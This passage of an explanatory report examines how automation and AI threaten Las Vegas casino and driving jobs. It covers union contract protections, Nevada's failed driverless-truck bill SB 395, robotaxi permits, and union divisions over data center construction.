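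Restrepo has not become more optimistic about what the resorts will do. He said in an NPR story carried by the radio station WYSU (2023) that they would replace workers with AI wherever they could do so without harming productivity, profits or the customer's experience. In October 2026 he told Reuters that the outcome depended on how employers used the tools, and that it would not be good if they used them only for "massive job displacement".

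Hotels can use the same robots to help a short-handed staff or to schedule fewer workers. Ried Floco, whose company supplies robots that carry hotel laundry and trash, told Vegas PBS that the company had not dismissed anyone at the hotels it runs. He gave the example of a day when only ten of 12 room cleaners come to work and the robots do the heavy carrying for them. But if ten cleaners can manage with the robots' help, another hotel could decide to schedule only ten every day.

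## What protection do union contracts give against automation?

The Culinary Union's 2023 contracts contain the strongest known protections in Las Vegas casinos. They require employers to give six months' notice of new technology and to pay workers who lose their jobs to it $2,000 for each year of service. These terms soften job losses but do not forbid them. They do not cover the call-center agents, valets and front-desk clerks who belong to the Teamsters. Local 986, the Teamsters branch for casino workers, does not appear to have published its own terms on technology.

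### The Culinary Union's terms

MGM and the union reached their agreement on November 9, 2023, less than 24 hours before a strike deadline. It covered more than 25,400 workers at eight resorts, according to the Culinary Union's *Tentative agreement reached between Culinary and Bartenders Union and MGM Resorts International* (2023). Workers at MGM, Caesars and Wynn then each approved a five-year contract with 99% of the vote. The Culinary Union (2023) reported that the three contracts covered 40,000 people.

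No official contract language was available when The Nevada Independent covered the deal. The known terms come from the union's summaries and from its chief negotiator, Ted Pappageorge, so they may leave out conditions or exceptions.

A casino must tell the union six months before it introduces technology that could affect jobs. Pappageorge told Ross (2023), in *MGM workers cast 99 percent of votes for Culinary union contract*, that union members can then help choose prototypes and vendors, and that the company must offer training to the workers affected. If the company still lays someone off because of the technology, it owes that person severance pay and six more months of health and pension benefits.

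Software that doesn't affect jobs when it arrives can eliminate them after an update. Pappageorge, the negotiator, said in *As VP meets with Las Vegas hospitality workers, there's still work* that the contract covers this too, and that "our language kicks in" if AI later eliminates jobs. This matters for call centers and check-in desks, where a company can improve a system for years without installing anything new.

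Some terms concern how technology affects workers who keep their jobs. The union can bargain over systems that track employees' locations or the messages they send each other, and the company must give notice before it shares workers' data with outside firms. Tipped employees are entitled to compensation if a technical failure leaves them unable to work. This would help a cocktail server whose ordering system goes down, but perhaps not one who loses tips because a drink dispenser is slow.

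### What changed from 2018

The union's 2018 contracts were the first to guarantee six months' notice, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *AI is already shaping the future of Las Vegas’ hospitality industry*. They also required companies to negotiate over new technology and offer free training, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Pandemic accelerates adoption of self-service tech in resorts*. *Hotel workers fret over a new rival* adds that companies had to try to find other jobs for displaced workers. These contracts predate MGM's 2019 drink dispensers, to which the Las Vegas Sun traced the protections.

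| Term | 2018 contracts | 2023 contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of new technology | Six months | Six months, with AI named explicitly |
| Training | Free | Required for affected workers and for new jobs |
| Severance | Yes, amount unknown | $2,000 per year of service |
| Health coverage after a layoff | Yes, length unknown | Six more months, along with pension benefits |
| Location tracking | No known term | Right to bargain |
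| Sharing of workers' data | No known term | Notice and a chance to bargain |
| Pay for tipped staff when technology fails | No known term | Yes |

Pappageorge described the $2,000 as an increase, so the 2018 payment must have been lower. Guszkowski reported that the union was asking in October 2023 for a guarantee that humans would be involved in personnel decisions, but the union's summaries of the final contracts don't include one.

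MGM could install the drink dispensers under this kind of clause as long as it met the conditions. When MGM announced the machines, its 2018 contract already guaranteed six months' notice, retraining and a chance to seek other jobs at the company, according to *Mechanical bartenders are mixing drinks at MGM Springfield*.

Some unions have won more control. The new contract of the Hotel and Gaming Trades Council, which represents hotel workers in New York, requires employers to give 120 days' notice and bargain before they make any change. The old contract let them introduce technology on their own. Kresge (2020), in *Union Collective Bargaining Agreement Strategies in Response to Technology*, found that some earlier American contracts, in a tradition going back to the 1940s, let unions block new technology altogether. The Culinary Union's notice period is longer than New York's, but no published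 summary of its contract mentions a veto.

### What a displaced worker would receive

Pappageorge gave the example of someone who has worked in a hotel for 20 years:

20 years × $2,000 = $40,000.

The union expected its average member to earn about $37 an hour, including benefits, by the end of the contract. At that rate:

$40,000 ÷ $37 ≈ 1,080 hours, or 27 weeks of full-time work.

The worker would also have up to six months on the payroll between the notice and the machine's arrival. Together, the notice and the severance provide about a year's income, which is substantial support for someone who has to find a new job after two decades in the same occupation.

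Most people who lose their jobs would probably get much less, because Culinary contracts protect long-serving workers from layoffs. According to the Culinary Union's *Layoff*, a company must lay off workers within each job classification by house seniority, or length of service at that property. Part-time workers go first. If a hotel eliminates a kitchen job, the newest kitchen worker leaves, even if that person works in a different kitchen.

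If a dispenser eliminated one bartending job, the casino would therefore normally lay off its newest bartender. A bartender with two years of service would receive $4,000, or less than three weeks' pay at the same rate. A bartender with 20 years would usually receive $40,000 only if the company eliminated most or all jobs in that classification.

The cost to the employer is also modest. A full-time job at $37 an hour costs about $77,000 a year, so a casino that replaces one such job with a $30,000 dispenser would recover the price in about five months. Severance would add almost three weeks for a two-year employee and about six months for a 20-year employee. These estimates leave out repairs and the extended benefits, but the machine would probably still pay for itself within about a year. The payments therefore help the worker more than they deter the casino.

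### Which layoffs count

The severance depends on the cause of the layoff, and a casino that cuts clerks during a tourism slump could blame weak demand even if kiosks later do the clerks' work. The union would have to show that technology caused the layoffs. The notice requirement helps by creating a record of when each system arrived and which jobs the company expected it to affect.

Workers laid off in a slump may have a different protection, the right of recall, which lets them return if the company needs them again. The 2023 contracts extended this right to as long as three years after a pandemic, economic crisis or natural disaster. Pappageorge said in Bloomberg Government's *Wynn Staff Seals Union Pact, Strengthening Hold on Vegas Casinos* (2023) that about 10,000 union members never returned after the Covid-19 layoffs, often because nobody called them back.

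Recall does little for a worker whose job has been taken over by a machine, because the casino has no vacancy to offer. That worker would do better to claim the technology severance, if the union can prove that technology caused the job loss. It is also unclear whether an ordinary fall in visitor numbers, like the one in 2025, would count as an economic crisis.

A casino can cut jobs without paying severance by not replacing people who leave, because the contract provides severance only to workers who lose their jobs.

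### How the union has used the clauses

In 2026, Pappageorge said that the union had invoked its technology protections "multiple times every month" since the 2023 contracts, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Las Vegas hospitality braces for AI, but automation leads the way*. Even at twice a month, that would be about 70 times in three years. He did not describe any of the cases. The union may mostly have requested information or meetings, which would show that the notice system works but not that it has saved jobs. No count of technology severance payments has surfaced.

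The union's membership at MGM gives a rough idea of how many jobs have been lost. MGM employed 25,400 Culinary members at its eight Las Vegas resorts in November 2023 and 25,000 across Nevada in June 2026, according to the Culinary Union (2026). The later figure looks rounded, so the difference of 400 may not reflect a real decline. Figures this rough would show a loss of several thousand jobs but not of a few dozen bartenders.

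In its June statement responding to a proposal to buy MGM, the union said its contracts would protect members through any change of owner. This could matter for automation because a buyer looking for savings would have to honor the notice and severance terms or negotiate new ones.

### What Local 986's contracts provide

The contract that MGM cited to Reuters does not cover call-center workers, who are outside the Culinary Union. Suppose a bartender and a call-center agent each lose their job to automation after ten years at Aria. The bartender should receive $20,000 and six months of benefits under the Culinary Union's terms. The agent would have to rely on Local 986's contract, and an agent at a center outside the Teamsters' bargaining units would have no union contract.

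Reuters did not report any severance, retraining or extended health coverage for the roughly 200 call-center workers whom MGM reportedly laid off in 2025. MGM may have paid severance under a Teamsters contract or a company policy. If all 200 had qualified for the Culinary terms and averaged ten years of service, an assumed figure, the severance alone would have cost MGM $4 million.

The text of Local 986's casino contracts has not been found, so their terms on technology, layoffs, recall and severance are unknown. In a 2020 layoff notice, MGM Resorts International told union members that their contract would determine whether they could take a less senior colleague's job, but it did not describe the rule.

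Local 986 could have technology clauses, since other Teamsters have negotiated them for decades. Kresge cites a joint committee, described in a 1966 government report, in which the Teamsters and California's food processors used state and federal money to study how machines were changing the canning industry. She also cites the Teamsters' 2018 contract with the delivery company UPS as an example of notice and joint committees. In Las Vegas, Local 631's 2026 trade-show agreement includes protections against automation.

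Detroit is a closer comparison. In November 2023, casino unions there negotiated severance pay and temporary health coverage for workers laid off because of technology such as automated check-in, Michigan Public (2023) reported. The council that bargained for them includes a Teamsters local.

Some union contracts, however, may not have such a clause. *Negotiating Tech* (Kresge, 2025) reviewed more than 500 American contracts and compiled technology provisions from just over 175 of them. Local 986 could show whether its own agreements have one by publishing the relevant pages.

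### New Teamsters at the front desk

Local 986 has been growing at MGM's hotels among workers whose jobs could be partly replaced by check-in kiosks. Front-desk staff at Park MGM voted 56 to 0 for the union, which was certified in August 2025, according to Hoodline's *Park MGM Front Desk Scores Rich First Union Deal on the Strip* (2026). The 82 workers' two-year contract from spring 2026 raises their pay by 10%, improves their pension and gives them access to the Teamsters' health plan.

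The Teamsters also mentioned "stronger workplace protections" at Park MGM, but did not explain them or mention automation in the announcement. The contract could still have an automation clause that the one-page press release left out, although a union that had won severance for displaced clerks would have had good reason to advertise it.

On December 7, 2026, the Teamsters (2026) announced that more than 100 front-desk workers at the MGM Grand had voted to join Local 986. The union gave higher wages as one reason for the vote. Focal News' *MGM Grand Front Desk Workers Unionize with Teamsters Local 986* (2026) predicted a fight over wages, benefits and working conditions, and reported that the Teamsters now had "wall-to-wall" representation at the resort. The Teamsters had used the same phrase after the Mandalay Bay vote in May. The phrase can only refer to the departments that the Teamsters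 organize, since the Culinary Union represents other workers at both hotels.

The two sides have yet to negotiate the MGM Grand contract, so it is not yet clear whether it will cover automation. If the talks take as long as those at Park MGM, the clerks could have a contract in the summer of 2027. The talks could address kiosks as part of working conditions, or the union could put pay first, as it did in its Park MGM announcement.

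The Teamsters' next regular chance to add technology terms at Park MGM should come in 2028, when their two-year contract expires. The Culinary Union's five-year contract with MGM should expire at about the same time, since its first raise took effect in June 2023. The two unions could then press the company for similar terms, though they don't have to coordinate.

### What the law requires

Even when a union contract has no technology clause, the National Labor Relations Act, the main federal law on private-sector unions, requires the employer to bargain in good faith over wages, hours and working conditions. Kresge describes contracts that let management choose the technology but recognize the union's legal right to bargain over its effects. That bargaining can cover who loses a job, how much severance they get and who operates the new machine.

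An employer's duty to bargain over the decision to automate is less certain. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that a company did not have to bargain over closing part of its business for economic reasons, but did have to bargain over the effects on workers. Unions can argue that replacing a clerk with a kiosk is different, because the hotel still checks in guests and has only changed how it does the work. Whether the employer must bargain depends on the facts and on the contract, in which the union may have given up some of its right to bargain.

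The duty to bargain also does not require either side to agree. If the two sides negotiate in good faith and reach a deadlock, the employer can generally impose its final offer. A contract is better for workers because it fixes severance in advance and lets the union take a dispute to an arbitrator.

The MGM Grand clerks gain some protection before they have a contract. Once workers have chosen a union, the employer generally can't change their pay or working conditions on its own while the two sides negotiate. If MGM wanted to cut the clerks' hours after installing more kiosks, it would probably have to bargain with Local 986 first.

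A second federal law, the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, requires employers with at least 100 full-time workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. They must also give notice when they close a site or a whole operating unit and at least 50 people lose their jobs.

An employer can't avoid the law just by spreading a layoff over several weeks, because smaller rounds at the same site within 90 days generally count together unless they have separate causes. This would apply to the "quiet rounds of layoffs" that MGM employees described in 2025 only if the rounds added up to a third of the staff at one site.

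The law has exceptions for events that an employer could not reasonably foresee, which MGM cited when it gave short notice during the pandemic. Layoffs caused by a planned chatbot would be unlikely to qualify. But employers do not have to state in the notice whether a machine caused the layoff, and the law provides no severance. Employers who fail to give notice can owe workers up to 60 days of back pay and benefits. The Culinary Union's six months' notice is about three times as long as the law requires, and it applies to new technology even if the employer never reaches the threshold for a mass layoff.

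### Who has no such protection

Some of the people most likely to lose casino jobs have no right to union protection, because federal labor law excludes supervisors and managers. Supervisors and managers made up most of the people cut at the Venetian and Palazzo in 2024. They count toward the threshold for a mass layoff and are entitled to notice of one, but their severance depends on company policy or an individual contract.

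Many casino restaurants are also non-union, even in hotels with a Culinary contract. Griffin Herlihy, a busser at Alexxa's in Las Vegas, told Guszkowski in 2023 that other places on the Strip were reportedly replacing bussers with small robots. Herlihy and some co-workers were trying to join the Culinary Union, partly to get protections before the technology reached them. Until they win a contract, their employer can introduce a robot without six months' notice.

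Uber and Lyft drivers have even less protection. As independent contractors, they have no right to bargain over robotaxis or to receive notice of a mass layoff. Some taxi drivers who lease their cabs may be in the same position, depending on how much control the company has over their work. A driver who loses half their weekly trips to driverless cars has not been laid off and receives no severance.

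## What have the Teamsters asked lawmakers to do about driverless vehicles?

In 2025 the Teamsters asked Nevada lawmakers to require a licensed human operator in heavy driverless trucks and some buses. The state Senate passed the measure, Senate Bill 395, 14 to 7, but the Assembly never voted on it. The bill did not apply to ordinary robotaxis, so it would not have protected taxi drivers, Uber drivers or casino valets.

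### What Senate Bill 395 required

Nevada generally requires an autonomous vehicle to carry a person who can take over the driving. Fully autonomous vehicles are exempt if they can reach a "minimal risk condition" when the driving system fails, for example by pulling over and stopping. The Nevada Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 395* (2025) would have ended that exemption for vehicles with a weight rating above 26,000 pounds, counting truck and trailer together, and for vehicles that have more than two axles and can carry eight or more passengers.

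Each of these vehicles would have needed a human operator with a commercial driver's license, seated where they could take manual control immediately. The operator would have needed training in running the vehicle and shutting it off, and would have had to meet all the usual qualifications for driving it, even while the software was driving. The rules would have been in effect from October 1, 2025, through September 30, 2035.

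The weight limit matches the weight above which federal rules generally require truck drivers to have a commercial license. It left out delivery vans and many smaller box trucks. Similar bills in California covered vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, according to CCJ's *California lawmaker makes third attempt to limit driverless truck operations in state* (2025).

The bill's text covered only vehicles that met both the axle and passenger limits. Safety+Health's *Nevada bill would require human operators in autonomous trucks and buses* described the limits as separate tests, which would have covered many more vehicles.

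| Driverless vehicle | Operator required? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor-trailer | Yes | Weight rating above 26,000 pounds |
| Full-size city bus with two axles | Usually | Weight rating normally above 26,000 pounds |
| Two-axle shuttle for 12 passengers | Usually not | Too light, and too few axles |
| Robotaxi | No | Too light, and too few axles |

The bill would have helped Nevada Teamsters such as Local 631's concrete truck drivers, but not Local 986's valets.

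### How the bill failed

Senator James Ohrenschall, a Las Vegas Democrat, introduced the bill on March 17, 2025. The Senate Committee on Growth and Infrastructure approved it three to two on April 9. The Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Growth and Infrastructure* (2025) records why two senators voted no. Ira Hansen wanted to help workers adjust to the technology but thought the bill would not do so and "may in fact harm this growing industry". Carrie Ann Buck said that the workforce needed to adjust as technology improved and described riding in a driverless car in Arizona, though the bill would not have stopped such a car from operating in Nevada.

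The full Senate passed the bill a week later. Democrats held 13 of the 21 seats, so at least one Republican must have voted for it.

The Assembly's committee was less supportive. On May 16 it sent the bill to the floor without recommending that members pass it, and three members voted against sending it at all, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill requiring CDL-trained human operator on heavy autonomous vehicles* (2025). The article reported that the committee saw conflicts between the bill and the existing legal definition of a fully autonomous vehicle and suggested more work on the wording. Citizen Portal uses AI to summarize public meetings, and the article misspells several names, so its account may contain other errors.

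The Assembly put off the bill on May 21 and again on May 22, according to FastDemocracy's *Revises provisions relating to autonomous vehicles* (2025). On May 23 it moved the bill to the chief clerk's desk, and a legislative deadline stopped the bill from advancing the next day. The official history doesn't include a reason. The wording may have needed too much revision, or supporters may have lacked the votes.

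Governor Joe Lombardo therefore never had to decide whether to sign it. The veto of a Senate Bill 395 listed in the Nevada Legislature's *Journal of the Senate* was for a different bill, from the 2023 session.

Most of the bill's public supporters came from unions. Its opponents included the technology industry group TechNet, the Nevada Trucking Association, two autonomous vehicle groups and Tesla, according to Open States' *SB 395* (2025). Tesla had a direct interest because it makes a heavy electric truck. Motional also opposed the bill, although its robotaxis were far too small for the rules to apply.

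### Were driverless trucks a safety risk?

Tommy Blitsch, who leads Local 631, told the Assembly committee that "the Teamsters Union is not anti technology" and that the bill was about safety and jobs. Tom Morley, who also supported the bill, warned about driverless semi trucks on two-lane rural highways. The Nevada Legislature (2025) listed a Thomas Morley, presumably the same person, as representing Local 631 and several other unions at another hearing that spring.

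In an appeal to the Senate committee that the Teamsters published, Blitsch said that cities with many driverless vehicles had seen "gridlock, stalled vehicles, and accidents". There is good evidence that vehicles have stalled. California legislator Lori Wilson said in a hearing transcribed by CalMatters that more than a thousand autonomous vehicles stopped for at least two minutes during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, and that first responders waited up to an hour to reach the company operating them. But nearly all the driverless vehicles in San Francisco are robotaxis, which the Nevada bill would not have restricted.

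The best evidence on the other side also comes from robotaxis. Greenhut (2025), in *Letter in Opposition to NV Senate Bill 395*, cited a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re that compared Waymo's insurance claims with those of human drivers. Waymo had 0.08 bodily injury claims per million miles, against 1.04 for human drivers, and 0.36 property damage claims against 3.08. Over the 25 million miles in the study, that works out as:

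25 × 0.08 = 2 injury claims, where human drivers would have had 25 × 1.04 = 26

25 × 0.36 = 9 property claims, where human drivers would have had 25 × 3.08 = 77.

These large differences undermine Blitsch's general claim that driverless vehicles are unsafe. But they are weak evidence about the safety of a driverless 80,000-pound truck at highway speed. Such a truck needs much more room to stop than a car and does more damage in a crash. Greenhut, who works for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, acknowledged that Waymo's technology was mainly for urban transportation.

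Opponents also pointed to human error. Paul Enos of the Nevada Trucking Association said it causes 94% of all crashes, and Greenhut attributed 87% of fatal crashes involving large trucks to driver error. Software doesn't get drunk or fall asleep, so it should avoid some of these crashes. But it can make other mistakes, such as misreading a construction zone, and the percentages don't measure how many crashes it would prevent.

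The possible safety gain in Nevada is also smaller than some of the industry's figures suggest. Jeff Farrah, chief executive of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, pointed out that more than 400 people had died on the state's roads in 2024. Greenhut put the total at 412 and said that around 10% of the deaths involved large trucks. Preventing all of those deaths would have saved about 41 lives, but driverless trucks would have prevented fewer, because other drivers cause some of the crashes between cars and trucks.

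Reason Foundation's *Nevada Senate Bill 395 could hinder autonomous vehicle progress* argued that Nevada needed no new powers because it already bans driverless vehicles that break traffic rules or can't stop safely after a failure. Falsely certifying that a vehicle complies is a gross misdemeanor, but an operator in a truck's cab might also prevent a crash that an honest company did not expect.

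A human operator would not cancel out the safety benefits of good software, since the truck could still brake or steer by itself. The stronger objection to requiring one is that companies would have less reason to buy the software if they still had to pay a driver, so fewer automated trucks would reach the road.

### Jobs, driver shortages and investment

The union's second appeal, to the Assembly, was mainly about jobs. Shane King, a Local 631 shop steward and a Teamster for 32 years, spoke of "protecting good-paying jobs", and Blitsch mentioned thousands of Nevadans who drive for a living, according to the Teamsters. Neither said how many of those drivers used vehicles heavy enough for the bill to cover.

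Greenhut quoted King's remark as a sign that safety was a "smokescreen" for protecting jobs, and said the union's statement did not mention safety problems. That was a fair reading of the union's appeal to the Assembly, but its appeal to the Senate had focused on safety. Greenhut sent the letter on May 29, five days after the bill died.

The opponents argued that driverless trucks would fill vacant jobs rather than replace drivers. Farrah said the country was short of more than 80,000 truck drivers, especially on long-haul and overnight routes. Greenhut cited a forecast by the American Transportation Research Institute, the trucking industry's research group, that the shortage would reach 160,000 by 2030. Both figures come from the industry. They may be accurate counts of the jobs companies can't fill at current wages, but companies could also attract drivers by paying more or improving schedules.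 Cheap driverless trucks would remove much of the pressure to do that, which could hold down pay even if nobody lost a job.

Greenhut also argued that the threat to truckers was overblown, because besides driving they secure cargo, inspect vehicles and deal with customers. Machines could not do many of these tasks, according to the 2019 article he cited. However, a trucking company could give those tasks to depot workers and use software for the highway driving. A long-haul driver in Las Vegas might then have to take a job at a loading dock instead.

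The bill would have allowed automated trucks as long as someone qualified sat in them, but industry groups called it a ban. Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, who sponsored the similar bills in California, objected to that label for hers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). For a company whose whole plan is to run trucks without drivers, though, the bill would have had much the same effect as a ban.

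Farrah warned that companies would not invest in Nevada under such a rule, and said that 16 states had rejected similar legislation. No state had adopted it, so its effect on investment was untested. The robotaxi companies' expansion in Las Vegas in 2026 is not evidence either way, because the bill would not have applied to their cars.

California has since strengthened the practical objection. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Aguiar-Curry's bills in 2023 and 2024, although the first had passed 105 to 6. Wilson said the state's motor vehicle department has now authorized companies to test and deploy 80,000-pound trucks with no operator. If Nevada passed its bill today, a driverless truck from California would need to pick up an operator at the state line. Motional's representative had raised the problem of interstate trucks at the Assembly hearing.

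### Labor and the robotaxi permits

The Nevada Transportation Authority held the vote that mattered most to taxi and rideshare drivers on August 20, 2026, when its commissioners approved up to 7,000 robotaxis. No objection from the Teamsters, taxi companies or individual drivers is known, but the meeting minutes could show one.

The Teamsters had a limited chance to speak to the Nevada Transportation Authority, which put the three applications on a 105-item agenda and allowed each member of the public three minutes per comment period. The commissioners could vote on the applications together, which would leave a speaker three minutes for all of them, plus the general comment periods at the start and end of the meeting. The docket number of Aviari, Uber's subsidiary, indicates that its case opened in July, so opponents had at most seven weeks to prepare.

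The commissioners could use the first-year limit on each fleet to protect drivers from a sudden loss of work, but the agenda shows that they gave each of the three companies as many cars as it had asked for.

It is unclear whether the law would have let them do so on the grounds of job losses. Limousine and tow-truck companies on the same agenda were seeking a "certificate of public convenience and necessity". Regulators traditionally grant these only if the public needs the service, and they may consider the harm to existing companies. Robotaxi companies apply for a permit instead, as rideshare companies do. The announced permit conditions do not cover employment, so a company can probably qualify no matter how many drivers it displaces. A union would have a better chance with an argument about safety, insurance or access for disabled passengers.

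The legislature passed one measure affecting autonomous vehicles in 2025. It changed the minimum insurance for rideshare companies, their drivers and some autonomous vehicle providers, according to the Nevada Legislature (2025).

### The "Keep Vegas Human" petition

An online petition called "Keep Vegas Human" dealt more directly with robotaxis than the Teamsters' bill did. In a March 13 update, *Robotaxis Partnering With Uber in Las Vegas This Summer*, its organizer, Derek P (2026), asked city and state leaders to review the effect on workers and public safety before robotaxis expanded further. The update followed Uber's announcement that it would offer rides in Zoox's cars. It said that thousands of local drivers depended on rideshare work and called for "reasonable limits on automation" without specifying them.

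The petition does not appear to have slowed the expansion, since the NTA approved the three new fleets five months later. There is no sign that the Teamsters organized or endorsed the petition, and the number of signatures is unknown. Its appeal to city leaders was unlikely to achieve much because the state issues the permits.

### Demands in Washington and the 2027 session

The Teamsters have asked for much the same rule nationally as in Nevada. Their president, Sean O'Brien, told a US Senate subcommittee that autonomous commercial vehicles needed human operators, according to Citizen Portal's *Senators and unions press for federal framework to govern autonomous commercial vehicles*. A federal requirement would cover trucks that cross state lines. But senators were also discussing a single national standard to avoid differing state rules, and a standard without an operator requirement could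 prevent Nevada from imposing its own.

At the same hearing, Chris Spear of the American Trucking Associations said widespread driverless trucking was a long way off. He said only Level 5, the highest of the five levels of automation, works without a driver. That is wrong, because Level 4 vehicles, such as Waymo's robotaxis, can also drive themselves with nobody at the controls, within set areas and conditions. A truck that could handle only one stretch of highway could still replace a driver there.

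The union's state campaigns have had a similar focus on large vehicles. In Alaska, Teamsters Local 959 supported a bill to require a safety operator in autonomous commercial vehicles. When a senator asked whether the bill applied to passenger cars, the sponsor said it was aimed at larger commercial vehicles, Citizen Portal reported. That focus makes sense for a union with many truck drivers, and lawmakers may find it easier to restrict trucks than a taxi service their constituents already use.

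Nevada's legislature normally meets every two years, and its next regular session opens on February 1, 2027. It is unclear whether the Teamsters will ask for a new version of Senate Bill 395. Any new bill would have to pass both chambers again and go to the governor elected in November 2026.

Lowering the weight limit to include robotaxis would put a paid operator back in every car and end Las Vegas's current driverless services. A fee on each robotaxi ride, like the one Atlanta's rideshare drivers have requested, would raise money for displaced drivers and let the services continue. Valets would need a separate provision, since most of them park cars for casinos and have never driven for a taxi or rideshare company.

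## Why do data centers divide the union, and how did that shape the 2026 election?

Data centers provide work for the union members who build them, but casino workers in the same alliance fear the AI that runs in them. The Nevada Teamsters responded by opposing an outright construction ban and asking candidates to support strong worker protections. Their apparent choice for governor, the Democrat Aaron Ford, defeated the Republican incumbent, Joe Lombardo, on November 3, 2026. Data centers were a major campaign issue, but there is no good evidence that fear of losing jobs to AI decided the result.

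### The work near Reno

Google, Switch, Tract and other companies own a growing cluster of data centers at the Tahoe Reno Industrial Center, in the desert east of Reno. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), the electricians' union, told Reuters that the center had generated 850,000 hours of work a month in 2026, about as many as in all of 2022. That is a twelvefold increase. At 40 hours a week, or about 173 hours a month:

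850,000 ÷ 173 ≈ 4,900 full-time jobs.

The number of people is probably lower because many work overtime. Christopher Williams, a 20-year-old apprentice, works 45 to 60 hours a week. If everyone worked those hours, 3,300 to 4,400 people could cover all the hours needed.

Williams had been a line cook earning $18.50 an hour and could not get enough shifts. In 2025 he moved from northern California to Reno, where he now earns more than $22 an hour. His hourly pay rose by about 19%, so most of the improvement comes from longer hours. At $22 an hour, with overtime at time and a half, a week of 45 to 60 hours pays $1,045 to $1,540, while a full 40-hour week as a cook would have paid $740. Williams had doubts about "data centers being built everywhere" but said that somebody else would take the job if he didn't.

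Williams is not a Teamster. A Gulf Times photo caption places him at the training center of UA Local 350, the pipefitters' union in Reno. Electricians also have their own union, so people outside the Teamsters work much of the 850,000 hours. Even if all 2,500 or so members of Teamsters Local 533, the northern Nevada branch, worked full-time at the industrial center, they would work about half of those hours.

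The boom may therefore bring the Teamsters a modest amount of direct work, mostly driving concrete and other materials to building sites. But their political director, Ross Kinson, has reasons to consider the other trades. The Teamsters need allies in the legislature and the state's union federation, and campaigning against data centers would put them in conflict with unions whose members depend on the work.

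### Temporary and permanent jobs

A data center takes far more people to build than to run. Electricians and pipefitters install the power and cooling systems, then leave for another site, while a smaller staff of technicians, guards and maintenance workers stays. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people spend two years building a data center and 100 run it afterward. Construction would provide 2,000 person-years of work, which the permanent staff would take 20 years to match.

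Construction workers expect projects to end, but they need another to follow, and the cluster near Reno offers years of consecutive projects. A moratorium, or temporary halt, on new construction would let Williams finish his current job but could leave him without the next one. Casino jobs have no planned end, and the valet Larry Goldfinger held that kind of job for nearly three decades.

Clay Mitchell, a county commissioner, told Reuters that the local economy had become more stable than when it relied mainly on gambling and tourism. Construction work has helped after a long slump, but the industry is also prone to slumps. If technology companies stopped expanding, thousands of workers could run out of projects at about the same time.

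The jobs near Reno are also a poor replacement for those that automation might eliminate in Las Vegas. The estimated 4,900 full-time jobs far outnumber the roughly 200 that MGM reportedly cut at its call center in 2025. But a laid-off agent would have to move about 400 miles and start an apprenticeship in physically demanding work, which is harder for a 55-year-old with a family and a house in Las Vegas than for a 20-year-old cook.

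### Where the unions stand

The electricians have been the clearest opponents of a moratorium. Their national union urged its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against construction bans and for strong labor standards, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use*. National Nurses United took the other side. Its co-president Jamie Brown said hospitals were using AI to justify unsafe staffing levels and called the growth of data centers a crisis for workers' rights.

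According to Reynolds, Nevada's unions have a milder version of the same dispute, which had not caused major divisions by October 2026. Some Teamsters want new construction slowed or halted, though it is unclear how many or which locals they belong to.

The Culinary Union has focused on technology inside the casinos, where its contracts apply, and it is unclear whether the union supports a moratorium. The state AFL-CIO has a strong reason to avoid taking a side because the federation includes both casino and construction unions.

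A union with no construction workers also supports data centers. Corbin Girnus (2026) reported in *This industry is the future* that the Clark County Education Association, a teachers' union, wanted lawmakers to stop trying to ban data centers and bargain with them instead, because it saw them as a source of money for schools.

A compromise could attach conditions to Nevada's tax breaks for data centers. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reported that Minnesota and Washington were considering bills that would grant data center tax breaks only if construction workers were paid prevailing wages, the standard local rates for their trade. That condition would help building trades workers but not hotel clerks. To help both groups, Nevada could also require companies to pay into a retraining fund for workers displaced by automation.

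### Would fewer data centers slow automation on the Strip?

Stopping data center construction in Nevada would probably have little effect on automation in Las Vegas casinos. A chatbot that answers an MGM guest can run in any state with a good internet connection, and Los Angeles is closer to the Strip than Reno is. Robotaxis rely mostly on onboard computers to drive, and drink dispensers don't need AI.

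Fortune's *Data centers are destroying states clean energy dreams* (2026) attributed Nevada's rapid growth in data centers to cheap land, tax breaks and the lack of a corporate income tax. Companies don't choose the state to be near the casinos, and if it stopped new projects, a developer could build in Arizona or Utah and sell the same computing power to the same hotels.

A national halt would have a better chance of slowing automation because it could make computing scarce. New York's governor imposed the first statewide moratorium in July 2026, and the governor of Texas paused new grid connections weeks later, according to Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026). If enough states imposed such limits, AI companies might have to raise their prices.

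Even then, higher computing prices might not save many call-center jobs. To use invented prices, suppose an agent costs a casino $30 an hour, or $2.50 for a five-minute call, and software can handle the same call for 20 cents of computing. If a shortage doubled the price of computing, the automated call would cost 40 cents, and the casino would still save $2.10. A moratorium would protect the agent only if it made computing many times more expensive or left the casino unable to buy it.

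Other arguments for a moratorium don't depend on casino jobs. Olivia Tanager of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, told Fortune that data centers were "probably the single largest natural resource issue of our time". Residents may also object to higher electricity bills or to a large industrial building near their homes. Halaly reported in *The nation's data center debate has reached Southern Nevada* that Henderson, next to Las Vegas, considered a 180-day pause on permits so its staff could study air quality, heat and suitable locations.

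### The town hall at Local 631

In August 2026, Democratic Representatives Ro Khanna of California and Steven Horsford of Nevada held a town hall on AI at the Las Vegas hall of Teamsters Local 631. Members of the Teamsters and the Culinary Union attended, along with people from the voter group Voto Latino. Khanna and Horsford argued that workers, not corporations, should benefit most from AI, the Las Vegas Sun reported.

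Kanie Kastroll, a casino dealer, had seen news footage of a robotic arm dealing blackjack at a Las Vegas trade show. She called it "painfully slow", but it still made her think that the machines were coming. She worried about what an improved version might do, since this one was a demonstration that had not replaced anyone.

The choice of venue suggests that the locals do not divide neatly into winners and losers. Local 631 has both construction workers, who can benefit from new building work, and trade-show workers, who have bargained over automation. Its members could reasonably want both more construction and limits on how employers use AI.

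### How the Teamsters chose candidates

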